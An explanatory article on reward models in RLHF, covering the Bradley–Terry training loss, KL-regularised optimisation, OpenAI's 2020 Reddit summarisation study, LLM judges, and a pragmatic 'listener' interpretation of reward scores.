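# What reward models trained on human preference comparisons represent

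## What is a reward model, and how is it trained on comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two outputs is better, so that the outputs people preferred get higher numbers. They then use the number to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. OpenAI used RLHF to train the first version of ChatGPT, and most large developers have used some form of it since.

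A reward model's score ranks outputs. It is much less obvious what the score measures, and the question remains open because nobody specifies during training what the score should mean.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

In most of reinforcement learning, the task includes a rule for calculating the reward. A program that plays a video game can use the game's score, and a thermostat can get a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Nobody has a rule like that for a good summary. A developer could reward summaries for being short or for sharing words with the original text, but a summary can do both and still be wrong about what happened.

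Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the problem using two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Neither poem is correct in the way that an answer to "Who is the president?" is correct, but readers can still say which one they prefer, and RLHF collects this kind of preference.

The idea took its modern form in work outside language. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) has a human overseer compare two short stretches of a system's behaviour and pick the better one, instead of assuming that the environment supplies a reward. Some tasks in this line of work involve simulated bodies that have many joints and are not shaped like humans. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that people find such bodies hard to control and struggle to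 judge whether any single movement is good. Comparing two stretches of behaviour is easier for them.

With text, too, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert gives this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well. When raters (the people who supply the judgements) compare answers, they also don't have to agree on what "4 out of 5" means.

A drawback of comparisons is that each one carries very little information. It records which output won but not why, and the winner may be a poor output that was compared with a worse one. Some developers ask how strong the preference is, for example on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but they commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Meta used preference strength to train its Llama 2 reward model, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing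 gains.

### From a choice to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the model they were training and earlier versions of it, and asked people to pick the better summary from each pair. Each judgement produces a preference comparison, which consists of the prompt $x$ (here the post), the chosen output $y_c$ and the rejected output $y_r$.

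The network that learns from these records usually starts out as a language model. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an internal vector at each one. Its last layer normally turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a small linear layer that reads the vector at the final token of the combined prompt and output and produces a single number, the score $r(x, y)$. Only this new layer starts untrained, so the reward model keeps what the language model learned about text.

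What remains is to connect scores to choices. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has some hidden positive strength $p$, and that the probability of item $i$ beating item $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

If the score is the logarithm of the strength, so that $p = e^{r}$, this becomes

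$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that raters prefer the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Adding 100 to the score of every output would change none of these predictions, so a score of 3.2 means nothing until there is another score to set beside it.

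Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it minimises the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss is small when the network scores the chosen output much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one higher.

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring output | Loss if the rater chose it | Loss if the rater chose the other |
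|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's, with a force equal to the probability the network had given to the response the rater rejected. If the preferred response already scored 2 points higher, the push is 0.12; if it scored 2 points lower, the push is 0.88. The network therefore changes most when it had given the rater's choice a low probability.

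Suppose 100 raters see the same two summaries, and 73 prefer the first. Those 73 choices push the scores apart and the other 27 push them back. For that pair alone, the two effects balance when the first summary scores about 1 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 73/27. This is why *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes its reward model as predicting the log odds that raters will judge a summary to be the better one. A large gap therefore reflects a lopsided split in the raters' choices, whether their individual preferences are faint or strong.

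The formula also assumes that preferences across pairs fit together in a way that raters' actual choices may not. If summary A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the reward gaps add up, so the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right. The assumption makes the model easy to fit, but fitting the model doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds.

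Raters often compare more than two outputs. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt have a lot in common, and mixing them freely into the data made the reward model overfit, meaning it learned quirks of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. Developers also usually train a reward model on its data only once to avoid overfitting.

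The "rater" doesn't have to be someone hired to compare texts. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) built about 15 million comparisons from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the reply with more net upvotes as the preferred one. It used the same loss as above, although voting on a forum is rather different from being paid to judge two texts side by side.

### What developers do with the score

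The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes $N$ outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four summaries score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first one. Only the order of the scores matters, so the first summary would still win if it had scored 7 or 70. The language model does not change, but it has to write $N$ outputs each time. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the winning outputs, a technique known as rejection sampling.

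The other main use is reinforcement learning. Here the language model in training, called the policy, writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Left to itself, this process can go badly wrong. The reward model learned from a limited set of outputs, and a policy that changes enough will start to produce text unlike anything the raters saw. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the results. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model from which the policy started:

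$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In this objective, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model and $D$ is the collection of training prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the policy favours outputs that the base model would almost never write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much weight the divergence gets relative to the score.

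This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy keeps the base model's habits and reweights them by the exponential of the score. Take two summaries that the base model is equally likely to write, with a score gap of 1. When $\beta$ is 1, the ideal policy writes the better one 73% of the time relative to the other, exactly the rate at which the reward model predicts that raters would choose it. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the figure is 88%. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy favours the better summary by about 22,000 to 1. A modest majority among raters has turned into near-certainty in the policy.

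So reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, depends on the size of the reward gaps between responses as well as on how the responses rank, and a small $\beta$ gives those gaps a great deal of weight.

### Where reward models stand in 2026

For a while after ChatGPT came out, RLHF was nearly all the training developers gave a language model after its initial training on text, but it is now one of several methods. The biggest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the program checks that the answer is 77, and if it asks for code, the program runs tests. This method doesn't need a reward model, and many developers also drop the KL penalty because such checks are harder to exploit than a learned score.

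Checkable rewards have replaced reward models in much of the training for mathematics and programming, but they are of little use for tasks whose answers can't be checked. In the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, an early Chinese reasoning model, the last stage of reinforcement learning combines checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

The closer alternative to a reward model is a language model used as a judge. A developer gives an existing language model the outputs and instructions for judging them, and asks for a verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, reports that judges that write critiques are gaining popularity, partly because they can use recent models' reasoning abilities. Language models are also cheaper than human judges, at less than a cent per comparison in 2026 against roughly a dollar or more, according to Lambert. A related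 approach has a language model write a checklist, called a rubric, for each prompt and rewards outputs for meeting its items.

Even so, Lambert finds that judges tend to trail trained reward models on tests designed for reward models, and that human data is still used. His rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while comparisons from a language model are consistent but share that model's biases. The leading companies do not disclose how they mix the two. Some still invest in preference-trained models at scale. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, used theirs in the company's training pipeline and saw gains of 4% to 8% on internal evaluations. Learned scores are still useful for tasks such as summarising a post, where no program can verify the result.

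### What the score might stand for

This leaves open what the number represents. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace RLHF back to strong assumptions, including that people's preferences exist and can all be quantified. They prefer to treat a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values. Their caution is sensible, but a target based on human choices presumably carries some information about the people who made them, and there are several views of what that information is.

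The score could be a person's utility. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* states the goal as learning a "latent human reward function", which already exists in the person and which their choices reveal. The score could instead be a prediction of a rater's verdict, without any assumption about what causes it. It could be a tally of votes, reflecting how often similar outputs beat the alternatives among people who disagree. It could be an automatic quality metric, learned to replace the formulas researchers use to grade summaries by machine. Or it could be a model of a listener, measuring how strongly a reader would infer that the output was meant to do its job, which for a summary is to give a short and faithful account of the post.

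## How does a reward model score a summary?

The main example for the listener interpretation is the summarisation reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which OpenAI published in 2020. The study's networks are small by today's standards, but it is still worth examining in detail because the researchers published their instructions to raters, measured how often raters agreed, and tested what the finished reward model had learned.

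### The posts and the raters

The researchers used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary labeled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They kept 123,169 of about 3 million such posts. They chose forums that a general reader could follow, dropped posts of more than 512 tokens, and kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, very roughly 20 to 35 words. They limited summary length to reduce its effect, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. About two thirds of the remaining posts concern relationships, so the typical writer is asking strangers for advice about a personal problem.

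Summarization was more often tested on news articles at the time, but copying an article's opening sentences works too well. Raters gave the first three sentences of a news article an average of 6.2 out of 7, and the human-written summary only 5.5. Copying the opening sentences works badly on Reddit posts.

The reward model learned from 64,832 comparisons. Some compared the poster's own summary, called the reference summary, with a machine-written one, and others compared two machine-written summaries. OpenAI's full public release is larger. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reanalyses all of it and reports 92,842 usable comparisons in the training part and 84,625 in the validation part, with summaries from 81 sources.

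The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to somebody who can read only the summary. For the raters they spelled this out as six things to look for:

- Essence: whether the summary represents the post well.
- Clarity: whether it is easy to read and expresses its ideas clearly.
- Accuracy: whether its information matches the post's.
- Purpose: whether it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
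- Concision: whether it is short and to the point.
- Style: whether it sounds like the post.

Items near the top of the list count for more. The researchers told raters that there were otherwise no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and that they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback. The researchers gave that feedback themselves and kept only the raters who agreed with them often enough. Nobody wrote down how much inaccuracy was acceptable in exchange for a fuller summary, so the reward model had to learn the balance from the choices of raters who had learned it from examples.

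One step in the procedure matters a lot for the listener interpretation. Before seeing the post, raters read the summaries and wrote down what each one seemed to say. The researchers called these notes "naive interpretations" and found that they brought out ambiguities raters might otherwise miss, presumably because someone who already knows the story fills in the gaps without noticing. The raters then read the post and compared the summaries, marking on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The reward model learned from which summary the raters preferred, and the notes played no direct part in its training. It is also debatable whether these raters were listeners, since they made their final choice after reading the post.

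Raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other about as often: 73% of the time on the subset they studied most closely, where raters agreed with them 77% of the time. Discussion settled many of the researchers' disagreements, raising their agreement to about 95%. Taking the majority verdict of three raters also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected only one judgement per comparison, because they wanted more comparisons. The reward model therefore learned mostly from single judgements that a second rater would have disagreed with more than a quarter of the time.

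### One number for a whole summary

The reward model reads the post and the complete summary together and gives them a single score, with no separate scores for individual sentences, accuracy or clarity. After training, the researchers shifted all the scores so that the reference summaries, which the posters wrote themselves, averaged zero. The shift doesn't change any predicted preference, but it makes the scores easier to interpret, since a score above zero loosely means that the summary is better than a typical reference summary.

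An invented case shows what the number leaves out. A woman posts that she lent her brother $2,000 for car repairs. He hasn't paid her back, he has just come home from a holiday, and their mother wants her to let it go. She asks how to raise the subject before a family dinner on Sunday. Here are two summaries:

> **A.** My brother spent the $2,000 I lent him for car repairs on a holiday. Mum wants me to drop it. How do I bring it up before Sunday's dinner?

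> **B.** My brother borrowed money from me and still hasn't paid it back, and I don't know how to ask him for it. What should I do?

Summary A covers nearly everything, but the post never says that the brother spent the loan on his holiday. Summary B is accurate and leaves out most of the story. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.1 and B a score of 0.3. The gap is 0.8, and the logistic function turns this into a predicted preference:

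$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(1.1 - 0.3) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8}} \approx 0.69$$

So the model predicts that 69 raters in 100 would choose A. To see why this doesn't reveal what decided the matter, pretend that a score is a simple sum of contributions from different qualities. (A real network computes nothing so tidy.) Two quite different reward models could then produce the same gap:

| Contribution to A's lead over B | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
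|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the post | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Accuracy | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Length | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Total gap | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Reward model 1 gives A a large penalty for the false claim but still scores it above the other summary because A covers so much more. Reward model 2 gives no penalty for the false claim, and most of A's lead comes from its length. The two models make the same prediction on this pair and incur the same loss, so the comparison can't favour one over the other. But if someone corrects A's claim about the holiday and changes nothing else, A's predicted share rises to 83% under reward model 1 and stays at 69% under reward model 2.

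The same trade-off appeared in the real data. The researchers discussed a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because she had grown up without her mother and feared crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which the post didn't say, but it also mentioned her trouble with the bridal party. The other was entirely accurate but covered only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. If raters in general split that way, the fitted gap would be 0.29, the natural logarithm of 4/3. Two equally accurate summaries that all the raters found nearly equal could produce the same gap.

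### What the researchers' tests found

OpenAI's researchers ran edit tests much like the one above. They asked raters to improve existing summaries with the smallest change that would do it, and then asked other people which version was better. The larger of their two main reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time. People chose it 84.1% of the time. (The appendix has slightly different figures, 83.7% and 85.6%.)

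Some of the edits changed only a word or two. In one summary, "a girl told me she loved me" became "a girl told me she liked me", and the score rose by 0.82, enough to raise an even chance of being preferred to 69%. In another, an edit changed the person someone was pining for from "a guy" to "my ex", and the score rose by 0.69. The model also made mistakes. One poster's friend had smashed his phone on seeing a picture of his tarantula, and when an editor changed what he had lost from "a good friend" to "a good phone", the score fell by 0.64. These examples show that one word can matter, but they come from edits that moved the score by more than 0.5, so they don't show how much a small edit usually matters.

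A second test swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the person who wanted to break up, for example, became the one who didn't. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the score depends on more than which words appear, because the two versions contain almost the same words. It is weaker evidence that the model compares summaries with the post, because some swapped summaries must sound odd on their own, such as one about a boss who is afraid of being fired by a new employee. A model could score those lower without using the post.

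A less prominent test fills most of that gap by comparing each post's real title with the title of another post from the same forum, treating both as summaries. Both titles read naturally and suit the forum, so the model has little to distinguish them by except the post itself. It again scored the real title higher 97.2% of the time.

The reward model favored longer summaries more than people did. When an improving edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, the rates were nearly equal, at 89.2% for the model and 88.6% for people, according to the appendix. People also accepted longer improvements more often than shorter ones, so some of the preference for length was probably already in the raters' choices, and the reward model then exaggerated it. That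 is understandable under a 48-token limit, since the longer summary usually does cover more.

Tests with two kinds of artificial summary revealed other shortcuts. The researchers compared a post's title with the same title written twice, and the larger model scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time. They also added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The larger model scored the unaltered summary higher 74.5% of the time, but the smaller one, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so only 34.3% of the time. Most posts in the training data do ask for advice, and the smaller model seems to have learned to give higher scores to summaries that end with a question, whatever the post's purpose. Purpose is one of the six things raters had to look for and is close to what the listener interpretation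 is about, so this result fits that interpretation poorly.

For reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8%, and doubling the number of training comparisons raised it by about 1.1%.

### Reward models against word overlap

Before reward models, researchers mostly graded summaries with ROUGE, a family of formulas that measure how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE needs no training, but a good summary can score poorly because its wording differs from the reference, and the order of sentences has little effect on the score.

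The researchers compared ROUGE, their reward model and the crude rule "pick the longer summary" by how often each agreed with a rater. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so no method could do well just by identifying the better model.

| Agreement with a rater's choice | Reddit, before preference training | Reddit, after preference training | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
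| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| The longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |

As the summaries improved, ROUGE's agreement with raters fell from about 57% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Raters also agreed with each other less on the improved summaries, because two good summaries from the same policy are hard to tell apart, so the drop counts less against ROUGE. The reward model's agreement with raters fell too, but it stayed well above chance and was about as high as a second rater's.

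The reward model learned only from Reddit posts, but on news summaries it agrees with human raters 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the raters agree with each other. Always choosing the longer summary matches the raters 62.4% of the time, so the model's advantage over counting words is about four points. The figure for agreement between raters also has a standard error of more than four points. The model seems to have learned something that carries over to news, but it is hard to say how much of it is about quality apart from length.

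A deeper problem with ROUGE is that it rewards resemblance to reference summaries that readers, with good reason, don't much like. The researchers examined 20 news articles where raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences to the human-written summary. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. News sites write these summaries as highlights for readers who have already seen the headline.

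Raters liked the summaries of policies trained on the reward model's score, but training much harder against the score eventually made summaries worse. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate references. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. When raters graded separate qualities, that policy had improved on all of them, most of all coverage, and across models the overall grade closely followed the coverage grade. A good part of the reward model's score may therefore reflect how much of the post a summary covers.

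### Reward models as metrics

ROUGE was a weak baseline even in 2020. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that better automatic metrics already existed, including ones that compare meanings, and that the OpenAI study didn't test its reward model against them. He argues more broadly that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job. Both score how good a text is, and both succeed to the extent that the score matches human judgement. The main difference is that a metric usually measures one defined quality, while a reward model has to cover whatever people might want from an output. Yet the two fields rarely cite each other, with citations between them making up under 10% of the total.

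If we view a reward model as a learned metric, it needn't model a listener to predict ratings well, just as ROUGE doesn't model one to score a summary. This view also suggests testing whether a general-purpose judge measures a single quality as accurately as a network trained only for that quality.

Gehrmann ran this test on data from *SEAHORSE* (2023), a Google collection of about 96,000 summaries in six languages. Raters answered six questions about each summary with "yes", "no" or "unsure". They saw only the summary for the first three, which asked whether it was comprehensible, free of repetition and grammatical. They then saw the article too, and answered whether it supported everything in the summary, whether the summary captured the main ideas, and whether the summary was concise. The order resembles OpenAI's reading step, but here the answers given before seeing the article are part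 of the data. The researchers trained a separate network for each question, so each summary gets six scores, and a low score indicates a particular fault.

Gehrmann gave several language models the raters' instructions for the question about support, usually called attribution. The table shows how closely each method's answers correlated with the raters' (1 is perfect). For the prompted models, it also shows how often their answers agreed with the raters'.

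| Method | Correlation with raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (overlap with the article) | 0.13 | – |
| Network trained on logical entailment | 0.43 | – |
| Network trained on SEAHORSE ratings | 0.59 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 0.42 | 72.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 0.45 | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.47 | 73.3% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.47 | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.48 | 73.8% |
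| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.50 | 73.9% |

The dedicated metric scores higher than every prompted model, although it is a 13-billion-parameter network that was already two years old. But the comparison is not quite even, because the figures in the top three rows are from *SEAHORSE* and cover its full test set of 18,330 items, while Gehrmann could use only 7,793 of those items for the prompted models. The dedicated network was also trained on *SEAHORSE*'s own ratings, so it could have learned habits peculiar to those raters.

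A more basic difficulty is that SEAHORSE raters agreed with each other on attribution only 73% of the time, about as often as the prompted models agreed with them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text. They might also be applying the definition more consistently than the raters did, and a correlation with noisy ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. He concludes that it remains unclear whether prompted judges have caught up with dedicated metrics on this task. Stronger models have come out since, so the ranking may have changed.

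Agreement with raters is also an incomplete guide to how useful a score will be. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, ask how much human-rated quality improves when a developer gradually shifts weight towards high-scoring texts. For small shifts they derive

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{d} + B\,d$$

where $d$ is the KL divergence between the new weighting and the old one. The coefficient $A$ is proportional to the correlation between the score and the human ratings. $B$ depends on the ratings of texts whose scores lie far from the average, which the correlation doesn't capture. Two metrics with the same correlation can therefore yield different gains. Choi and colleagues tested the formula on several datasets, one of which was SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with human ratings, and it predicted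 gains on new items better than a formula with $A$ alone.

### Scoring summaries in 2026

Researchers still use the Reddit task, but they no longer always have people compare the summaries. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026), three open language models are prompted to choose the better summary by considering accuracy, coherence, conciseness and helpfulness, so each verdict still combines the four qualities.

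Asking raters about qualities separately can reveal differences that an overall preference hides. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of five language models on five datasets. Human summaries won 66% to 90% of comparisons among crowd raters and 70% to 95% among model judges, with each model barred from judging its own work. The model judges found the human summaries more informative and faithful, but several models matched or slightly beat the human writers on coherence and conciseness. The overall result is the reverse of the 2020 result, in which raters usually preferred the policy's summaries to the references. The difference is probably partly due to the 2020 references, which were Reddit users' hurried TL;DRs and so were easier to beat.

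Prompted judges also have weaknesses. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) finds, from more than 94,000 judgements, that judges favour their own summaries more strongly when those summaries share fewer word sequences with human-written ones. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) shows that a judge's verdict on two news summaries can depend on which comes first in the prompt, even when length is controlled. A reward model of the 2020 kind can't have this order bias, because it scores each summary without seeing the other.

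A judge model may encode some of what its score leaves out. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the SummEval summaries on one criterion at a time. They compared the ratings with those of experts using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and a negative value is systematic disagreement. Agreement was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, relevance and consistency with the article, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency. The prompt may partly explain the negative values, because its criteria included having no formatting problems and the SummEval summaries are all in lower case.

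The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the experts' ratings from each model's internal activations just before the model gave its own rating. On fluency the probes reached 0.56 and 0.60, using only a few dozen features of the activations. They usually beat the models' own ratings on the other criteria too, though Gemma's own consistency ratings were better than its probe's. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on 1,280 expert ratings while the models were given none, and because summaries of the same article could appear in both training and testing. Even so, the probes could only succeed if the activations contained information about the summaries' quality. Haldar and colleagues also found that each criterion had its own set of informative features, and that in seven of the eight cases more of these features marked bad summaries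 than good ones.

They studied prompted judges rather than trained reward models, but a reward model also computes its score from a much richer internal vector. The vector for summary A, with its false claim about the holiday, could well differ from the vector for a merely incomplete summary in ways a probe could detect, even if both summaries scored 1.1.

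## In what sense could the score be a model of a listener?

The listener interpretation starts from how people understand each other. Someone who asks "Did you like the film?" and hears "The music was nice" will probably conclude that the other person didn't like it. Listeners work out what a speaker was trying to do, and speakers choose their words with this in mind. *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers* (Nguyen, 2023) argues that RLHF produces a speaker of this kind, with the reward model predicting what the listener will infer.

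### Speakers who predict their listeners

The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2012. The family of models that grew out of it is called Rational Speech Acts (RSA). *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, a later review (Goodman and Frank, 2016), explains RSA with a game about three faces. The first face has a hat and glasses, the second has only glasses, and the third has neither. One of them is the speaker's friend, and the speaker can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". People who hear "glasses" tend to pick the face with only glasses, although the word fits two of the faces.

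To explain this, the theory begins with an imaginary literal listener, who rules out the faces that the words don't fit and does nothing else. "Hat" leaves this listener with one face, while "glasses" leaves two equally likely ones. The speaker then chooses an utterance $u$ to convey the true face $w$, with probability

$$P_S(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha \log P_{\text{Lit}}(w \mid u)\big) = P_{\text{Lit}}(w \mid u)^{\alpha}$$

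So the speaker favours utterances that are more likely to lead the literal listener to the right answer. The exponent $\alpha$, usually called the rationality parameter, controls how strongly. At 0 the speaker picks at random, and at very high values always picks the most informative utterance.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the friend has both a hat and glasses. The literal listener would find the friend for certain after "hat" and half the time after "glasses", so the speaker says "hat" two times in three. If the friend has only glasses, the speaker always says "glasses". A real listener who hears "glasses" can apply Bayes' rule. The speaker would certainly say "glasses" if the friend has only glasses, and would say it one time in three if the friend has both, so the probability that the friend has only glasses is 75%. With an $\alpha$ of 4, the speaker would say "hat" 16 times in 17 when the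 friend has both, and that probability would rise to 94%.

These predictions do well in simple games. In one experiment, participants divided $100 in bets among the possible answers, and their average bets correlated strongly with the model's probabilities. But Goodman and Frank point out that most later work tests only listeners. Real speakers work under time pressure and often say more than they need to, as in "glasses and no hat". RSA is better supported as an account of what listeners assume about speakers than as an account of how speakers choose their words, which is the account Nguyen needs.

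Speakers also have habits, and some utterances cost more effort than others. *(RSA)^2* (2025) shows that adding a cost for each utterance is equivalent to multiplying by a term for how readily the speaker would say it anyway:

$$P_S(u \mid w) \propto P(u) \cdot P_{\text{Lit}}(w \mid u)^{\alpha}$$

The speaker's choices are therefore a product of habit and a predicted listener, and Nguyen finds the same product in RLHF.

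### What the listener is supposed to infer

*Pragmatically Informative Text Generation* (Shen, Fried and colleagues, 2019) applied RSA to summaries before Nguyen did. Its listener was a network trained to predict the source sentence from a sentence of the summary, and the summariser favoured summaries that made this prediction easy. The paper's two methods improved ROUGE on news articles by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

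The effect is easier to see in their other task, describing a restaurant from a list of facts. The ordinary system called Fitzbillies a family-friendly coffee shop near the river. With a listener added, it also mentioned the cheap English food and the top customer rating, because a listener couldn't recover those facts from the shorter description. *GLIMPSE* (2024) does something similar for reviews of scientific papers, with a listener that predicts which document a summary describes.

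In all of these systems the listener infers content, whereas Nguyen's listener infers the task. In his illustration, the text describes a man called Tom who gets up at six, has breakfast, showers, exercises, reads the news and leaves for work. The speaker summarises this as Tom doing his morning routine and going to work. Nobody could recover the six o'clock start from that summary, but the listener doesn't have to. The listener infers the speaker's intention $z^*$, which is to give a concise, faithful summary.

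Nguyen's listener also has the original text. Nguyen writes the listener as $L(z \mid y, x)$, the probability of inferring the intention $z$ from an output $y$ to a prompt $x$. In summarisation, the prompt includes the original text, which the listener needs to judge whether a summary is faithful.

The two summaries of the post about the unpaid loan show the difference. A listener who wants the content would get a false belief about the brother's holiday from summary A. Nguyen's listener asks whether someone trying to be concise and faithful would have written A. The false claim makes that less likely, but a summary that omits most of the story, as B does, also seems unlike a serious attempt. A single judgement about intention could therefore combine coverage and accuracy, as the raters' choices had to.

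This is still an odd thing for a listener to infer, because someone who reads a TL;DR rarely wonders whether the writer was trying to summarise the post. The inference only makes sense against alternatives, such as joking or venting, which Nguyen doesn't specify. He also concedes that the score covers only the target intention, and that it reflects a person's immediate judgement, not the output's later effects.

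### From a bounded speaker to RLHF

Nguyen's argument has four steps. He first treats summarising as a communication game, which the speaker wins if the listener infers $z^*$. A speaker with unlimited computing power and a perfect copy of the listener could try every possible text and choose the best:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y} L_{\text{real}}(z^{*} \mid y, x)$$

Neither people nor language models can do this. In the second step, Nguyen therefore introduces a bounded speaker with two components. A base speaker proposes sensible candidates, and an approximate model of the listener, $L_{\text{ToM}}$, predicts what each candidate would convey. (ToM stands for theory of mind, the psychologists' term for attributing mental states to others.) The bounded speaker multiplies the two:

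$$S(y \mid z^{*}, x) \propto S_{\text{base}}(y \mid z^{*}, x) \cdot L_{\text{ToM}}(z^{*} \mid y, x)$$

A writer might draft a summary out of habit and estimate the probability that a reader would see what she was trying to do. She keeps the draft with that probability and otherwise starts again. The summaries she keeps follow exactly the distribution given by Bayes' rule when the prior is the base speaker, or what she would write before considering the reader, and the likelihood is the predicted listener.

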